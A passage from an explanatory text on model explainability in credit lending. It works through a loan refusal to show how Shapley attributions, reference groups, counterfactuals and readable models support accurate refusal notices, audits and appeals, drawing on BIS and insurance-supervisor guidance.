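Supervisors also want banks to understand their own models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviews guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability explicitly, but many of the requirements across them depend on it. For example, a bank can hardly show that a model is conceptually sound if nobody can say how it uses its inputs.

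In one document they discuss, from 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors does name methods. It suggested that insurers could make the use of a complex system conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognizing their limits. Insurers are not required to do this, and "Shapley values" doesn't specify a calculation without a removal rule.

The same association describes how an insurer might use SHAP to explain a premium. The customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These percentages don't show the direction of each effect. If a good driving history had lowered the premium by 40 euros while the vehicle raised it by 30 and the location by 20, the insurer could report the same figures. The customer might then worry about their driving record even though it had lowered their premium.

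Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanations can be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the input, or seem plausible when they are misleading. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for a complex model. They would also allow a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs much better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a mechanism that stops the model in extreme situations.

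This is a reasonable way for a bank to manage its own risks. But a refused applicant is entitled to reasons however accurate the model is, and a mechanism for stopping the model doesn't provide them.

### A refusal, step by step

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. One applicant has a predicted risk of 28%, three missed payments, debts of 22,000 euros, a yearly income of 24,000 euros and nine years at the same address. The lender's model is an ensemble of 100 decision trees with 14 features, but for people like this applicant it behaves according to a few simple rules:

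- It starts at 21.5 percentage points.
- One missed payment adds 6 points, and two or more add 12.
- Each 1,000 euros of debt adds half a point.
- Each 1,000 euros of yearly income removes half a point.
- Each year at the same address removes half a point.
- Rent and the remaining features have no effect.

An analyst wouldn't normally know these rules, but they let us check what the lender says.

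The analyst begins with the purpose of the explanation. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused, and the notice must give the main reasons. The analyst therefore needs to explain this applicant's predicted risk, in percentage points. An average ranking of features over all customers would not explain this refusal.

For the removal rule, marginal attribution is suitable because the notice should describe what the model used, and conditional attribution could credit rent. The analyst still has to choose a reference group, and the two comparisons in the US commentary give different results.

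| Feature | Share compared with all applicants | Share compared with borderline approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +9 | +3 |
| Debt | +6 | +5 |
| Income | +3 | +2 |
| Years at address | −2 | −1 |
| Rent | 0 | 0 |
| Average risk of the group | 12 | 19 |
| This applicant's risk | 28 | 28 |

Missed payments come first in one column, but debt comes first when the applicant is compared with people who only just passed, because those people often have missed payments too. Borderline approvals are arguably the better reference group for someone who asks why they didn't pass, but the US commentary accepts both. A notice that gives two reasons would name the same two with either group, but if it gives only one, that reason would depend on the group. The lender should choose the group before it sees the results and use it for everyone. Otherwise, it could pick whichever reason is more convenient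 in each case.

The third decision concerns data and access. For this calculation, the lender needs records of past applicants but no causal graph. Access is harder if the lender buys its scores from another company, as the Austrian phone operator did. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Under the guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, a bought model is unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

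Computation time also depends on this access. The lender can compute exact marginal shares from its own trees and 1,000 reference rows in at most 6.4 million small steps. If the model belongs to a supplier and each request takes a tenth of a second, sampling 1,000 random orders of the 14 features takes about 14,000 requests, or 23 minutes per applicant. Reliable conditional shares would take far longer.

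Finally, the lender carries out the checks from the previous section. The shares add up, since 12 + 16 and 19 + 9 are both 28. If the analyst changes the top feature, missed payments, from three to two, the risk stays at 28%. Changing it to zero lowers the risk to 16%, and the applicant would pass. The share of +9 is correct, but it doesn't show how one fewer missed payment would change the risk.

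### Which sentences the lender can defend

The lender now has to put the result into words. The table shows some sentences it might consider.

| Sentence | Can the lender defend it? |
|---|---|
| "Compared with all past applicants, your missed payments added 9 points to your predicted risk." | Yes |
| "Missed payments were the main reason for the refusal." | Only if it names the reference group, because debt comes first compared with borderline approvals |
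| "Your rent made no difference." | Only after confirming that the model doesn't use rent, because a share of zero can hide an effect |
| "If you had owed 6,000 euros and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan." | Yes, after running the model with this debt |
| "One missed payment fewer would have lowered your risk." | No, because the model treats two and three missed payments alike |
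| "If you pay off 16,000 euros, we will approve the loan." | No, because the model and the applicant's other details may change |
| "People default because they have missed payments." | No, because the shares describe the model and not the causes of default |

Sarpong and Commey list claims of the last kind among three misreadings they have seen in published work. Another misreading is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's share. For this applicant, debt has a share of 6 points, but another 1,000 euros of debt would add only half a point.

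The table's first sentence is easy to defend because it is narrow. Many applicants would find the fourth more useful, and the lender can write it without Shapley values by running the model once with a different debt amount.

### Recording how the lender got the numbers

A court or auditor may want to repeat the calculation years later. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which a lender could adapt for its own records.

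The checklist's first three items define the question: the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the reference group. The next four describe the calculation: the removal rule, how coalitions were chosen, which axioms the method satisfies, and the sample size and remaining error. The last three cover the evidence: a test of whether the attribution responds to the model, measures of accuracy and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. Two researchers proposed the checklist, and no regulator requires it.

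The example is a credit model with 14 columns, explained using Tree SHAP with 1,000 reference rows. The whole report takes one paragraph, which shows that good records needn't be long. It includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

The example gives a measure of accuracy but none of stability, and the checklist calls for at least one of each. Its statement that there is no sampling error is true only for the 1,000 rows used in the calculation. Another 1,000 rows from the same training data could give somewhat different shares.

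In addition to what the checklist asks for, a lender should keep the model version used for the decision, the applicant's data as the model received them, and the exact wording of the notice. The model version matters because retraining can change the reasons. Without these records, someone could reproduce the shares but not judge whether the notice was true.

If two explanations of the same decision disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. The analyst then compares the removal rules and reference groups, and measures each method's error against a longer run. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a real disagreement between methods.

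### Debugging, audits, appeals and advice

Attributions can be rougher for debugging than for other uses, because an engineer can test each lead. Suppose an engineer sees that the application number has a large share in many predictions. The number may reveal the date of the application, and default rates may have changed over time. The engineer can remove the column, retrain the model and measure the difference. If the lead is wrong, the lender has lost only a few hours. But small shares don't prove that a model is free of errors. If the training data contain wrong labels, for example, the model will learn from them, and there may be no column with an unusually large share.

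An audit needs stronger evidence. An attribution share of zero for sex proves little about whether a lender discriminates by sex, because other columns can carry the same information. To test for direct use, the auditor can change only the recorded sex in many applications and run the model again. To find indirect effects, the auditor also has to compare approval rates and errors between men and women. Part of this comparison is usually impossible, because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. A model's owner can make attributions misleading, so an auditor needs access to the model and the data and shouldn't rely on the owner's explanations.

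The first thing to check in an appeal is whether the data are correct. The European court treats access to one's data and an explanation of the decision as separate parts of the same right, and an applicant needs both. The attribution shows where an error would matter most. Suppose our applicant finds that two of the three missed payments belong to someone else. With one missed payment, the predicted risk is 22%, and the lender would still refuse. If all three belong to someone else, the risk is 16%, and the lender would approve. Neither result can be worked out from the share of +9, so the lender has to run the model again with the corrected record. If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant also needs to know what else the officer considered.

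Advice on what to change is the most demanding use, because it concerns the future. In the model, paying off 16,000 euros lowers the applicant's risk to exactly 20%. In real life, the applicant might pay off the debt by moving to a cheaper flat, which would reset the years at the same address to zero and raise the risk by 4.5 points. The lender would need to know how such changes are connected, and a causal graph can help with this. The lender would also have to promise to use the same model when the applicant returns, or say clearly that it makes no such promise.

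### Running the model instead

A lender may not need attributions for questions about one feature. Several of the answers above came from running the model with changed inputs, and these direct tests take less computation than attributions and are easier to understand, although they too can use off-distribution inputs.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the features that would have led to a different decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. In their example, the bank would have approved a mortgage if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower.

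Finding the change is easy for one feature if the risk never falls as that feature rises. The analyst tries a debt halfway between 0 and 22,000 euros, keeps the half that contains the limit and repeats. Eight runs are enough to find the limit to within 100 euros. Combinations of features take longer to search. With 20 values for each of 14 features, trying every pair of features takes 36,400 runs, and trying every set of three takes about 2.9 million, or roughly 49 minutes at a thousandth of a second per run.

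The smallest change is hard to define. Our applicant would have passed with any of the following: 16,000 euros less debt, 16,000 euros more income, no missed payments, or another 16 years at the same address. There is no obvious way to compare 16,000 euros with 16 years, so the lender chooses which change counts as smallest, and could choose one that is useless to the applicant. It would be fairer to give several options and exclude those that nobody could act on.

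Counterfactuals also omit some of what attributions show. An applicant told only about debt wouldn't learn that, compared with all applicants, missed payments added more to their risk than debt did. A lender can use marginal shares to choose the reasons and a counterfactual to explain what would have changed the result. The lender should run the model to confirm the counterfactual before sending the notice.

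### Models that people can read

The lender could also choose a model that needs no separate explanation method, such as a small decision tree or an additive model with one term for each feature. If the lender had used the six rules above instead of the 100 trees, anyone could calculate the applicant's risk by hand as 21.5 + 12 + 11 − 12 − 4.5 = 28. The applicant could also see from the rules, without any estimation, that a second missed payment adds 6 points and a third adds nothing.

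A readable model still leaves some questions open. The two columns of shares would be the same for the six rules, so the main reason would still depend on whether the lender compares the applicant with everyone or with borderline approvals. If features are strongly related, another set of rules might predict defaults equally well but give different reasons. A model also stops being readable as it grows. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

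A lender can test on its own data whether a simple model is less accurate than a complex one, which is the usual objection to simple models. If the readable model is about as accurate, the lender has little reason to use one whose decisions it must explain with estimated shares. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They also mention the view of Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models don't always predict better. The forest data described earlier are an example of this.

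This option hardly exists for photographs and long texts. The additive models of bird photographs were far less accurate than a standard network, and no known list of readable rules answers questions about documents as well as a language model. Someone who has to explain such a model can still test it directly, for example by removing the passage an attribution marks as important and checking whether the answer changes.
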